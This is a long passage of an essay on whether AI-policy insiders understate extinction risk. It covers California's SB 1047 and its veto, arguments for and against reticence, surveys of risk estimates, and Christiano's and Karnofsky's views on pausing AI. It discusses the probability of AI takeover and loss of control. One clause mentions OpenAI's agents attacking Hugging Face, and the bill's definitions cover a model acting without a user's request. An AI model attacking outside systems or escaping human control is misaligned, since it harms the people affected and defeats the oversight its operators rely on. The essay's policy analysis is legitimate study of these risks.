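The charge of understatement depends more on whether the bill named the danger that worried its drafters. Its opening findings warn that AI without proper human controls could help create weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, but they don't mention extinction. Soares calls this the faintest of allusions, which seems fair. The idea of loss of control does appear later, in the definitions, where a safety incident includes a model acting on its own without a user's request.

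The bill's wording is harder to call anyone's understatement, because a bill is a joint product and its wording is weak evidence of any one drafter's beliefs. Astral Codex Ten lists three co-sponsors, one of them a progressive nonprofit whose main interest was a public computing cluster for researchers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who carried the bill, may have cared about lesser harms as well, and Soares grants that Wiener may have wanted it written this way. But Soares guesses that the drafters would have written it very differently if they had thought the whole world already saw the race to superintelligence as insane.

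### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in high-stakes settings. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

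Senator Wiener's office complained that this reasoning faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Astral Codex Ten argued more rudely that nobody really held the opinion about small models, and attributed the veto to wealthy technology investors to whom the governor owed favours. That account comes from the losing side and relies on anonymous sources, but nobody disputes that there was heavy lobbying. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid concerns that it would hamper innovation.

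### Two readings of the failure

Soares advised the bill's drafters, while they were writing it, to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction and that preventing extinction requires regulation with strong enforcement. After the veto, one of the drafters told him that this advice had proved dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if they had watered it down a little more.

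Soares drew the opposite lesson. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would entrench the existing technology giants. Soares thought these remarks showed that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal young industry, because nothing in it indicated otherwise.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Neither remark, as Soares quotes it, mentions SB 1047, and both men were federal politicians with no vote on a state bill. People in Sacramento had certainly heard about extinction, since the Assembly committee's analysis of June 2024 opened with a warning from AI company staff that loss of control could lead to it. The press used similar language. For example, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described the bill as aiming to limit "the most existential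 threats" of AI. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that people often cast the bill as a choice between innovation and regulation, which is roughly what Soares says went wrong.

Shlegeris argued against the advice itself. He said a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and said it surely would not have been the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it and who, he thought, probably persuaded Newsom.

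In his reply, Soares conceded more than he had in his post. He explained that he had wanted a differently shaped bill that dealt with the extinction threat directly, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He had no strong view on whether such a bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters at the time that it would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

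Soares and Shlegeris therefore roughly agree on how likely SB 1047 was to pass, but disagree about what it was for. Soares thinks its effect on the debate was between neutral and quite bad. In his view, it may have turned Cruz and Vance against regulation, and it implied that annual reports could deal with the problem and that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously. Shlegeris thinks the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law. One commenter sided firmly with Soares, saying that a stronger, clearer bill would have been politically impossible, so its backers would have dropped it, and that this would have been better than what happened.

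### Why the episode can't settle it

Soares admits that he and the drafter each saw their own view confirmed, so the evidence didn't favor either one. You would expect a veto if bills with muffled warnings usually fail, and also if controversial bills usually fail. Someone who thought a veto was 70% likely under each theory should not shift toward either one after seeing it.

The details don't help much in deciding between the two views either. Softening the bill won it at least one supporter. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version and came out in favour after the drafters incorporated its feedback. But support in the state Senate seems to have shrunk over the same period. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* gives an early Senate vote of 32 to 1, and the 29 to 9 vote in Astral Codex Ten is apparently the one on the final text. The drafter can attribute the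 lost votes to lobbying, which had grown fiercer by then, while Soares can attribute them to the message.

Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, and the Assembly passed it by about three to one. It failed because the governor vetoed it, and even its supporters disagree about why he did. One person's decision is weak evidence of how politicians respond to warnings.

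A later bill seems to support the drafter's approach. In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. SB 1047 would have made developers keep the ability to shut a model down, whereas SB 53 contained "a disclosure requirement only" on this point, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. That fits the theory that a weaker bill passes more easily. But Soares had already partly accepted that theory, and a year of rapid AI progress separates the two bills. His complaint was that the laws passed this way don't address the danger.

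Soares and his friends have interpreted politicians' remarks about AI risk differently. When Cruz asked Musk on a podcast about "killer robots annihilating humanity", Soares's friends thought Cruz was being dismissive, while Soares thought he was starting to think about the right subject. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China wouldn't pause too. Some friends thought Vance was intent on a suicidal race, while Soares was glad that he had engaged with the real issue. Soares may be right both times, but someone who counts both scorn and worry as progress will rarely find a reaction discouraging.

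The drafter has moved a little in his direction. The drafter said the early endorsements of Soares and Yudkowsky's book were "slightly breaking" their own model of what people could say in Washington. But they still weren't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because plain speech working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

### A version for people who expect less doom

Soares's advice may also be useful to people who don't think that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. One commenter, who disagreed with him about a good deal, thought that a speaker could present a more modest position as sensible, such as that there is a real threat to humanity's existence and that society should do more about it than it is doing. The commenter didn't believe that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They advised speakers to pick a position that they can state without embarrassment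 and then not sound ashamed of it. The commenter wasn't convinced that people should always share their concerns, and meant the advice only for those who had decided to.

The commenter's test drops most of what makes Soares's position controversial. It requires no view about a halt, and an adviser who thinks the risk is 5% can pass it as easily as one who thinks it is 25%. It is also easier to abuse. The adviser who thinks the risk is 25% could say "society should do more about this" with complete confidence and leave the senator thinking the risk is about 2%. She would pass the commenter's test but fail Soares's, because he asks speakers to convey how dire they think the situation is.

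Another commenter worried about the opposite error, in which a speaker relies on the size of the stakes. People constantly hear that they should attend to some unlikely danger because it would be so terrible, and they have learned to ignore this argument. This person had read comments on sceptical blogs and thought that many outsiders already believed AI safety people were arguing this way and resented it as a trick. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, but answered that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the chance is small. Others objected that they knew of informed sceptics who put it at about 1% or lower, and such people are being candid when they call the chance small.

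The participants came closest to agreement about stopping AI development. One described people who privately think "obviously I wish it would stop" but fear a badly designed halt, and end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue with safeguards. Another admitted to having sometimes done this, and said they were now trying to say more consistently that they wish people just wouldn't build the thing. They could say so in one sentence without giving up any of their doubts about a halt.

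## The view that reticence is legitimate

An insider can wish that nobody were building superintelligence and still question whether she has to say so at every meeting. Reticence is normal in most jobs, and people who defend it among insiders give five arguments. Two of them, tact and the duties of an office, are reasons to keep quiet about a belief. Two more are reasons to ask for less than you want, either because only a modest request can pass or because a bold one might discredit the modest one. The fifth is that many insiders don't firmly hold the belief that their critics want them to admit to.

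### Tact

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended reticence in a 1998 essay, "Concealment and Exposure". In one of his examples, two people meet at a cocktail party shortly after one has published an unfavourable review of the other's book. They talk a little stiffly about real estate, and neither mentions the review. Nagel thinks they are right not to. Both know about the review, so neither deceives the other, and mentioning it would force them to quarrel on the spot. He thinks such conventions separate what people must respond to together from what each can deal with alone.

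By the same reasoning, an adviser who thinks AI may kill the senator's grandchildren doesn't have to say so at a reception, or when someone politely asks what she does for a living. Volunteering one's p(doom) to everyone is tiresome and probably not very persuasive. Leahy and Alfour's rule doesn't require this either, since it covers public statements about grave matters.

Nagel's account justifies less of insiders' reticence than it seems to, though, because he grants that unspoken conventions can deceive people who don't know them, such as children and outsiders. The two guests at the party know what they are avoiding, but a senator may have no idea that people in AI policy often leave out the possibility of extinction. That would make him an outsider in Nagel's sense.

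Nagel was also writing about a different kind of secret. D'Arcy, reviewing Nagel's 2002 book *Concealment And Exposure* under the same title, says its part on public and private life deals especially with sexuality. When Nagel extends the convention of reticence to people seeking public office, he has in mind personal facts he considers irrelevant to the job. He says people in his own circles have plenty of freedom to voice general disagreements. If some things are for people to respond to together, a technology that may kill all of them must be one, so by Nagel's own distinction it should be discussed openly.

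Tact is still a good guide to when and how to raise the subject, and Soares agrees that a speaker can be perfectly polite to a senator. But tact can't justify never raising the danger with the people whose job is to deal with it.

### Speaking for an office

A legislative aide speaks for her senator when she meets lobbyists. If she told them that AI had a one-in-four chance of causing human extinction, they would wonder whether the senator thought so too, and he would have to answer for an opinion he had never given. A civil servant presenting a minister's policy is in the same position. Keeping such opinions out of official work also protects people who worry about AI. They would rightly object if an official who thought the danger was nonsense let that opinion affect how he presented a safety law.

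The restraint matters even more for a fellow, who works in a government office while an outside programme pays her salary. If she used the post to campaign for a halt, she would confirm any suspicion that her funders had put her there to do it.

Organisations have a related difficulty when they have no single view to state. Leahy and Alfour imagined Open Philanthropy issuing a press release saying that a sane world would stop AGI progress. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy there when he wrote about this, says that Open Philanthropy has no single institutional view of this kind. He also says that its AI teams spend almost no time advocating specific policies, and that they fund people who disagree with each other and sometimes push for nearly opposite policies. If that is right, Open Philanthropy couldn't honestly have issued the press release, although individual staff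 could have signed one.

The obvious answer to the argument from office is that insiders can speak as individuals, and some do. Muehlhauser has written that building superintelligence in conditions much like today's would probably kill everyone or leave them with almost no power. He calls this his inside view, and says he is more agnostic once he gives weight to what other people think. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, states in his forum profile that his posts and comments don't represent the company's positions. Holden Karnofsky, who had been helping to get RSPs adopted, began *We're Not Ready* (2023) by saying that the views were his own and not Open Philanthropy's. He then disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He wrote the post because several people had told him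 it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause.

These people work for a funder and a company. A Senate aide probably has much less freedom, because a newspaper reporting her personal post would print the senator's name next to hers. Readers also can't learn from a disclaimer how far the job has shaped the opinion, although Karnofsky's disclosures at least let them guess.

The better objection is that an aide's duties limit what she says to outsiders on the senator's behalf, but not what she tells the senator himself. He employs her partly to hear what she thinks is important about the subjects she covers. If she believes that the danger is enormous but gives him only the arguments about competition with China, she is failing in her role and can't use it as an excuse. A think tank adviser has even less of an excuse when a senator has invited her for her judgement, since she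 doesn't speak for his office at all.

The argument for reticence works best for official documents. Soares wanted the drafters of SB 1047 to state the danger plainly in the bill itself, not only in private or when someone else raised it. But they were writing a bill for Senator Wiener to carry, so it wasn't theirs to use to state their own beliefs.

### Asking for what can pass

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) is an unusually open example of second-best advocacy. He estimated that very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs), effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He also wrote that a world united around minimising catastrophic risk could cut it significantly further with a global, long-lasting and enforced pause on frontier AI development, including a moratorium on producing some kinds of computing hardware. He didn't think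 voluntary RSPs could replace regulation. When a commenter called the tenfold figure wild, he explained that it assumed international coordination to regulate AI, and that even this would take significantly less political will than an immediate global moratorium.

Part of the case for working on the weaker policy is that doing so may reduce expected risk more. Suppose a global halt would remove 95% of the risk, and campaigning for it would make its adoption one percentage point more likely. Suppose a good regulator would remove only 60%, but an equal effort would make its adoption ten points more likely. The campaign for a halt then removes about 1% of the risk in expectation, and the campaign for a regulator removes 6%. These numbers are invented, but anyone whose real estimates look like this should work for the regulator.

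One reader thought that Christiano's sentence about a global pause needed to be "shouted from the rooftops". They feared that the public would take "responsible scaling policy" to mean that it was perfectly safe to keep pushing ahead. Another commenter accepted that the sentence was true, but wanted people to shout that the existential risk was real, not that a sufficiently good pause would solve it. This commenter thought that many causes had suffered from a kind of purity test, which forces scientists to endorse the most extreme policy even if it isn't the best one.

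As a comparison, the commenter imagined every climate scientist having to endorse the idea that ending capitalism would solve climate change. They thought the idea true but useless to the climate cause, because there are much more effective ways to deal with climate change than a communist revolution. They thought scientists should be clear about the risks, but that nobody should force them to endorse a policy they don't support in practice just because it would work in theory.

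The replies attacked the comparison in several ways:

- It isn't clear that ending capitalism would solve climate change, since that depends on what replaces it.
- A revolution is a radical disruption, whereas a pause means not doing something.
- Even a successful revolution wouldn't be the most effective climate policy, whereas a successful pause of the right kind would be the most effective AI policy.
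- Saying that a policy would solve the problem if it happened isn't the same as endorsing it, and a speaker can say in the same sentence which policy they think will work best in practice.

The last of these is the strongest. A campaigner can use the arithmetic to decide where to spend her effort, but it doesn't give her a reason to hide her first choice, and Christiano stated both.

The defender of reticence answered that this was a lot of nuance to convey to the general public. Joe Collman, whose reply is quoted in a comment on *AI #35* (2023), an issue of an AI newsletter, said he didn't need the point on bumper stickers. He did want it in every detailed statement about policy, including ARC Evals' post on responsible scaling policies (RSPs), every RSP and every proposal for regulation. He wanted everyone with significant influence on policy to know that people in the field regard a good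 pause as the ideal, and that the only arguments against it concern whether the right kind of pause is achievable. Another commenter added that critics object to people who think a halt would be the best policy but don't say so because it is unlikely to happen, and that critics don't ask people to back a halt they expect to go badly.

The climate comparison also leaves out how much people infer about a danger from the remedy proposed for it. A climate scientist who privately dislikes capitalism can keep quiet about it and still give the public an accurate temperature forecast. A senator can't check a forecast of AI risk as he could a temperature forecast, so he is likely to judge how worried a specialist is partly by what she asks for. She can leave out her ideal remedy without misinforming him much if she gives him her full estimate of the risk, but if she withholds both, he has only her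 modest request to judge by.

Some supporters of RSPs were not obviously settling for second best. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger welcomed campaigns for a pause because they built public support for regulation, but complained that they lacked a coherent policy. He regarded good RSPs as basically necessary as a first step. Someone who holds that view and campaigns for RSPs is asking for what they think should happen next, even if they would want more later.

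An insider who is waiting for the right time to ask for more may also wait indefinitely if she has never decided what would make her speak up. The commenter who quoted Collman had often heard that the "pragmatists" in AI governance supported strong regulation but were "not allowed to say it" yet. By late 2023, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning publicly that AI could cause extinction, and the commenter thought the time had come to say it. Instead, the commenter often saw people dismiss global limits on computing power, or an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, as infeasible. The commenter acknowledged that they might have been talking to the wrong people.

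The commenter also pointed out that people who say AI progress is hard to predict can be strangely confident about politics. The arithmetic is very sensitive to political estimates. If campaigning for a halt raised its chance by seven percentage points instead of one, the halt would become the better cause.

### The fear of discrediting the modest proposal

People who use the image of the Overton window often hope that a bold proposal will widen the range of acceptable ideas and make the next boldest proposal look moderate. tlevin, a forum user who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy and posted in a personal capacity, thinks that some of the AI safety policy community relies on this image too much. He grants that, in theory, an idea from outside the window can narrow it, but he thinks the image hides this possibility because nobody accidentally closes a real window while trying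 to open it.

He prefers models in which a radical proposal makes you, your allies and your other ideas look unreasonable. Policymakers have very little time, so they judge proposals quickly, relying on signals of credibility and consensus. If someone associated with a testing bill has been calling for a worldwide halt, a staffer may take the bill less seriously as well.

tlevin also observes that the more effective people in Washington tend to look for small wins, which are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. For example, once a law requires companies to test their models, a rule about what happens when a model fails is a smaller step. On this view, an insider who asks only for the testing law may be taking the quickest route to the halt she wants.

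He said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side, asked for studies, and thought an ideal movement might contain both kinds of advocate. His argument is about proposing radical changes, so it defends modest requests better than modest warnings. The commenter who made the climate comparison would also treat the two differently, shouting about the risk while keeping quiet about the perfect pause.

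But if policymakers judge an idea by the credibility of the people who voice it, silence from credible people damages the idea. In the comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares complains that his friends in policy concede too much. He says many people in Washington think that sceptics like the AI scientist Yann LeCun represent the scientific consensus and that only a few radicals disagree, whereas Soares thinks the real consensus is much closer to seeing a serious problem. Each insider may be prudent to leave alarming claims to others, but if they all do, only people with no reputation to protect will make those claims, which will go on sounding like something only such people believe.

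Muehlhauser thinks most of the concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, and little of it from splashy public communication. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' responsible scaling policies, export controls on chips and the equipment for making them, and some technical research. He also thought public argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had automated little of the economy and caused few deaths.

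However, he acknowledges that writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people behind these achievements years earlier, and says public argument may be necessary, though far from sufficient. He says people who believe some version of "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" should argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because he considers a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

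Muehlhauser's list shows at most that quiet work gets results, and it includes policies, such as RSPs, that Leahy and Alfour think did harm. People can also work out of public view without understating the danger. Someone who spends years negotiating a technical code can tell the other negotiators exactly why she is there, even though the public may never hear of her. Muehlhauser's observation is a good answer to anyone who thinks insiders should spend their time on public appearances, but it has little bearing on what they should tell the people they work with.

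### Doubt about what stopping would mean

The arguments so far have assumed that the insider knows what she thinks, but she may be unsure. Soares complained that people talking to officials convey their uncertainty about the odds of doom when they could say confidently that "this is ridiculous and should stop". A commenter who put the risk at about 25% replied that they couldn't honestly make that statement without being more specific, because in many possible futures the people campaigning to stop AI would make matters much worse.

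The commenter offered a loose analogy with Iran. Leftists there argued confidently that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. In some sense they were correct, but the regime could have ended in many ways, and the 1979 revolution led to an Islamic republic that later crushed much of the left. The commenter concluded that "this should stop" can be true in a sense and still be a bad thing to broadcast.

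A halt to AI could also go wrong in several ways. One country might stop while others continued, or a country might join and later pull out. People might keep improving models that were already public. A commenter on Christiano's post, who put the risk of catastrophe at about 60%, guessed that a strong international treaty would lower it only to about 50%, even if it came into force. In March 2026 they added a note that they no longer agreed with this forecast. Someone can evidently change their mind about the value of a halt and be sincere throughout.

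The risk of a botched halt matters less the more likely you think doom is without one. Suppose a third of the halts we might get would cut the risk to 10%, and the rest would be botched. If the risk starts at 25% and a botched halt raises it to 35%, the average after a halt is about 27%, slightly worse than doing nothing. If it starts at 90% and a botched halt raises it to 95%, the average is about 67%, and almost any halt would be worth trying. These figures are only illustrative, but they explain why Soares finds "this should stop" so easy to say, and why someone who puts the risk at 25% can share his alarm and still hesitate.

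Another participant in the thread was unconvinced that doubt explains much. They guessed that people who convey uncertainty to officials do so mainly because they fear their position is unpalatable. Each explanation could be true of some people, and an official couldn't tell which applied to the person speaking.

The best reply to the Iranian comparison is that, even granting its point about variance, a speaker who can't honestly say "this should stop" can usually still say that she wishes nobody were doing it. The commenter who raised Iran accepted this, but still objected to calling the situation "unacceptable by any normal standards of risk management", because no normal standard exists when the future of humanity is at stake. They thought the phrase sounded as silly as Britain or America invoking normal risk management when debating whether to join the Second World War.

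If an adviser tells a senator, "I wish nobody were building this, and I don't know a safe way to stop it," he learns both that she is alarmed and that she has no good plan for a halt. If she mentions only her doubts about a halt, he may well conclude that she is content for AI companies to carry on. An Iranian leftist could likewise have said that the Shah ought to go and that he was afraid of who would come next. That would have made him a less useful recruiter for the revolution, but nobody could have accused him of hiding anything.

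### When the adviser's silence starts to mislead

The adviser described earlier puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% by mid-century and would favour an indefinite global halt. Suppose she works at a think tank, and the senator's office asks her to explain the testing bill to twenty of his staff. She goes through the clauses and doesn't mention extinction. This is only reticence, because the office asked what the bill does, and nobody can infer much about her own fears from a summary of it.

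A month later the senator calls her in and asks what he should do about AI. If she only recommends the testing bill, she begins to mislead him. She can easily return to reticence by telling him that this is the best bill with a chance of passing, and that she would want a good deal more if it were possible. He still wouldn't know her estimate of the risk or her view of a halt, but he would know there is more to ask about.

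If he asks how much more, she can decline to say, as long as he can see that she is declining. She can't tell him that the bill "deals with the serious risks", or that stopping is a naive idea, since she believes neither. Uncertainty doesn't excuse these answers, because she could tell him she is uncertain. Her position at the think tank excuses them only if he knows that she is giving him the think tank's position. If he introduces her to a colleague as someone who will say what she really thinks, she has to either correct him or say what she really thinks.

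Her silence can also become misleading without her saying anything new. Suppose the senator tells a reporter that the experts he has met think the danger is small, and she realises she is one of them. Until then she could say she hadn't foreseen his conclusion. Now she knows about it, and a short call to his office would correct it. If she doesn't call because she is afraid he won't invite her back, she is letting him believe something false to keep her access, and the critics' charge is true of her.

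## Whether policy insiders say less than they believe

The adviser is easy to judge because the example states what she believes, but critics don't have that information about real insiders. To prove that an insider understates the risk, a critic would have to show that the person gave two audiences, such as a colleague and a senator, different answers to the same question. The answers would have to concern the same outcome over the same period, and be given close together, since people change their minds.

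Evidence that compares insiders' private and public statements is rare. Insiders mostly share their private views in conversation, and listeners usually feel bound not to repeat them with names attached. Survey researchers promise confidentiality, which encourages frankness but prevents anyone from matching answers to the people who gave them. What insiders tell legislators is sometimes private too. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Sanders would hold a closed bipartisan session on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A closed session leaves no transcript to compare with what Hinton tells newspapers.

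That leaves weaker evidence, starting with what insiders say when nobody will publish their names.

### Estimates given in confidence

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked that year's attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine were 70% or more.

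The typical answer from leaders in the field, a one-in-four chance of disaster, is a poor guide to what any of them ought to tell a senator about AI. A critic could take it as the belief that insiders hide, which would make their organisations' talk of "tail risks" look evasive. But the question doesn't mention AI, so the answers include every other cause, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad.

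The probabilities of AI takeover and human extinction can differ widely. Shlegeris, commenting on the results, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies roughly a 9% chance of extinction. Shlegeris could truthfully tell one person 35% and another 9%, and someone who compared the two answers would think he had understated the risk.

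People argued more about the sample than about the wording. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Another commenter named five camps that a fair sample would include, among them campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. People who think the risk is tiny are also unlikely to attend a summit about it.

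The survey is even less useful for testing the critics' other claim, that insiders privately want a halt, because the organisers didn't ask about it. One respondent wished for a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and would have given it much more of the field's resources. Respondents overall wanted more effort on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and leaned slightly against more effort on the risk of AI itself seizing power. They were judging where extra work would help, not which danger is bigger. Still, an attendee who talks to a senator about dictators using AI may be raising the concern they think most neglected, rather than substituting it for another.

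A newer survey comes closer to the policy staff the critics have in mind. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveys 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026 and kept them confidential. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years at less than 1%.

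Those answers are compatible if "outside human control" includes something like an AI agent that escapes its operators and does limited damage. They also show that many officials can worry about control without believing what Soares or Yudkowsky believes. Forecasters sit somewhere in between. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The figures look alike and measure different things:

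| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| National security practitioners | AI operating outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33% |
| National security practitioners | AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of them said 10% or more |
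| National security practitioners | Extinction caused by AI | Within fifty years | Most said under 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if AI progress is slow | Deadly global catastrophe involving AI | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | Deadly global catastrophe involving AI | By 2100 | Median 10% |

There is decent evidence for the simplest rival explanation, that many policy people sincerely consider the probability of extinction low. An official who tells a senator that extinction is very unlikely is probably expressing the view most of these practitioners gave in confidence. That official would find it harder to defend calling loss of control far-fetched, since 87% of respondents put its probability at 10% or higher.

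Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through professional networks and then through those respondents' suggestions. They sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. They warn that people who think AI matters may be overrepresented. If so, the typical official's private estimates are probably even lower than the survey's.

One result hints that officials hold an opinion they don't voice. Fifty-six respondents estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and gave the highest risk they thought society should accept. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The foreword, by a retired air force general and the think tank's head, calls this a verdict that the security community has reached but its institutions have not acted on. But officials can say exactly what they think and still fail to change policy. Nobody asked the respondents what they tell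 their superiors, so the result doesn't show whether they say less than they believe.

### Honest error at Open Philanthropy

Critics of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) disagree about what it did wrong. Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint to Leahy and Alfour's. He thinks that the funder and effective altruists in general, especially those in Oxford, expected AGI too late and underestimated the chance that superintelligence would end in ruin. He says these beliefs controlled the money, and that the people who held them publicly promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

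Yudkowsky cites two well-known reports as examples. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median estimate of about thirty years until AGI, and Joe Carlsmith's estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the organization's view, and that his institute should expect decisions about its funding to be based on something like them.

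If this is right, the funder wasn't understating its views in those years. A foundation that secretly believed the risk was 50% would have no reason to base its grants on a published estimate of 5%. Yudkowsky thinks the calm tone did harm anyway. He imagines a passenger shouting for everyone to get into the lifeboats while someone in a much more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. Even if the second speaker sincerely believes that estimate, announcing it may keep people out of the boats.

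He asked for evidence against his account, and several people replied:

- William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, pointed out that Toby Ord, as typical an Oxford effective altruist as anyone, had a median of about 15 years for AGI in 2017.
- Ord himself described an exercise that year in which eight people, most of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, privately plotted their forecasts. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034.
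- Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra had forecast something much more demanding than AGI, namely AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. His own median for that is still about 2045.
- A commenter called titotal thought it odd to call the estimates bad when neither AGI nor the ruin has arrived.

Owen Cotton-Barratt granted that the funder's beliefs differed from Yudkowsky's in roughly the way Yudkowsky described, but he saw the reports as earnest attempts by staff to work out the truth and show their reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest. He argued that they had ended up with self-serving beliefs because they underestimated how hard it is to keep the wish to please funders and friends from influencing their forecasts. Yudkowsky calls this error, though Alfour would call some of it lying.

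MacAskill's reply contains one piece of evidence for a gap between public statements and private beliefs. His subjective impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. If so, the group's best-known publication was less alarming than its members' private views. But the report was Cotra's own analysis, not a poll of her colleagues, and MacAskill's impression conflicts with what Yudkowsky remembers the staff saying. Neither recollection is reliable enough to settle the matter.

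### One person with two estimates

Yudkowsky has also suggested that effective altruists use milder language about AI risk, such as "It seems hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone or not", largely because of what people can say in polite company. Muehlhauser, who has held an alarming inside view since 2010, denies that this is true of him. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he says he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how confident a person can be about poorly understood technologies in poorly understood circumstances. His more agnostic view has not consistently been that superintelligence will "probably" kill everyone.

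Muehlhauser therefore has two estimates and has published both, so quoting the first against the second doesn't prove that someone like him is understating the risk. The expert opinions he has to weigh vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

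Having two estimates does make understatement easier, though. An adviser could give colleagues the estimate from her own reasoning and give senators the average of everyone's estimates, without ever stating a number she doesn't hold. She would still be answering the same question differently for two audiences. She can avoid this in two sentences, by telling the senator that her own reasoning leads her to "probably" and that she is less sure when she considers who disagrees.

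### Two statements from October 2023

There is less need to guess what Christiano and Karnofsky believe. Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* appeared on the day that Leahy and Alfour accused him of silence. In it he wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He called the risk from rapid AI development "very large" and thought that a sufficiently competent state would regulate at once. He gave no overall probability. The closest he came was to say that even a tenfold cut would leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't "responsible".

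He thought a global pause would be costly and was unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of danger, so he didn't campaign for one. He expected mixed effects from a partial pause, in which Western countries stopped large training runs but chip production continued. Development might move to places with laxer rules, and developers might later catch up faster because they had more hardware. So he didn't want a pause to be the only option considered.

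Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready* by the end of the month, declaring his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10% and 90% if sufficiently advanced AI came soon and on roughly the current path. A senator could learn little from so wide a range, except that even its low end is alarming. Karnofsky was more definite about policy. If everyone shared his views, regulation would enforce a global pause on general improvements to AI, on building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and on research into algorithms that would contribute. The pause would end only when it was clear how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or moving in small steps between pauses.

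He held back from campaigning because he feared a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while researchers moved elsewhere, or a ban might cover training runs but not algorithms and chips, so that progress would speed up sharply once the ban ended. He thought responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could attract people who considered his fears far-fetched, because they could agree to pause under certain conditions without agreeing that those conditions were near.

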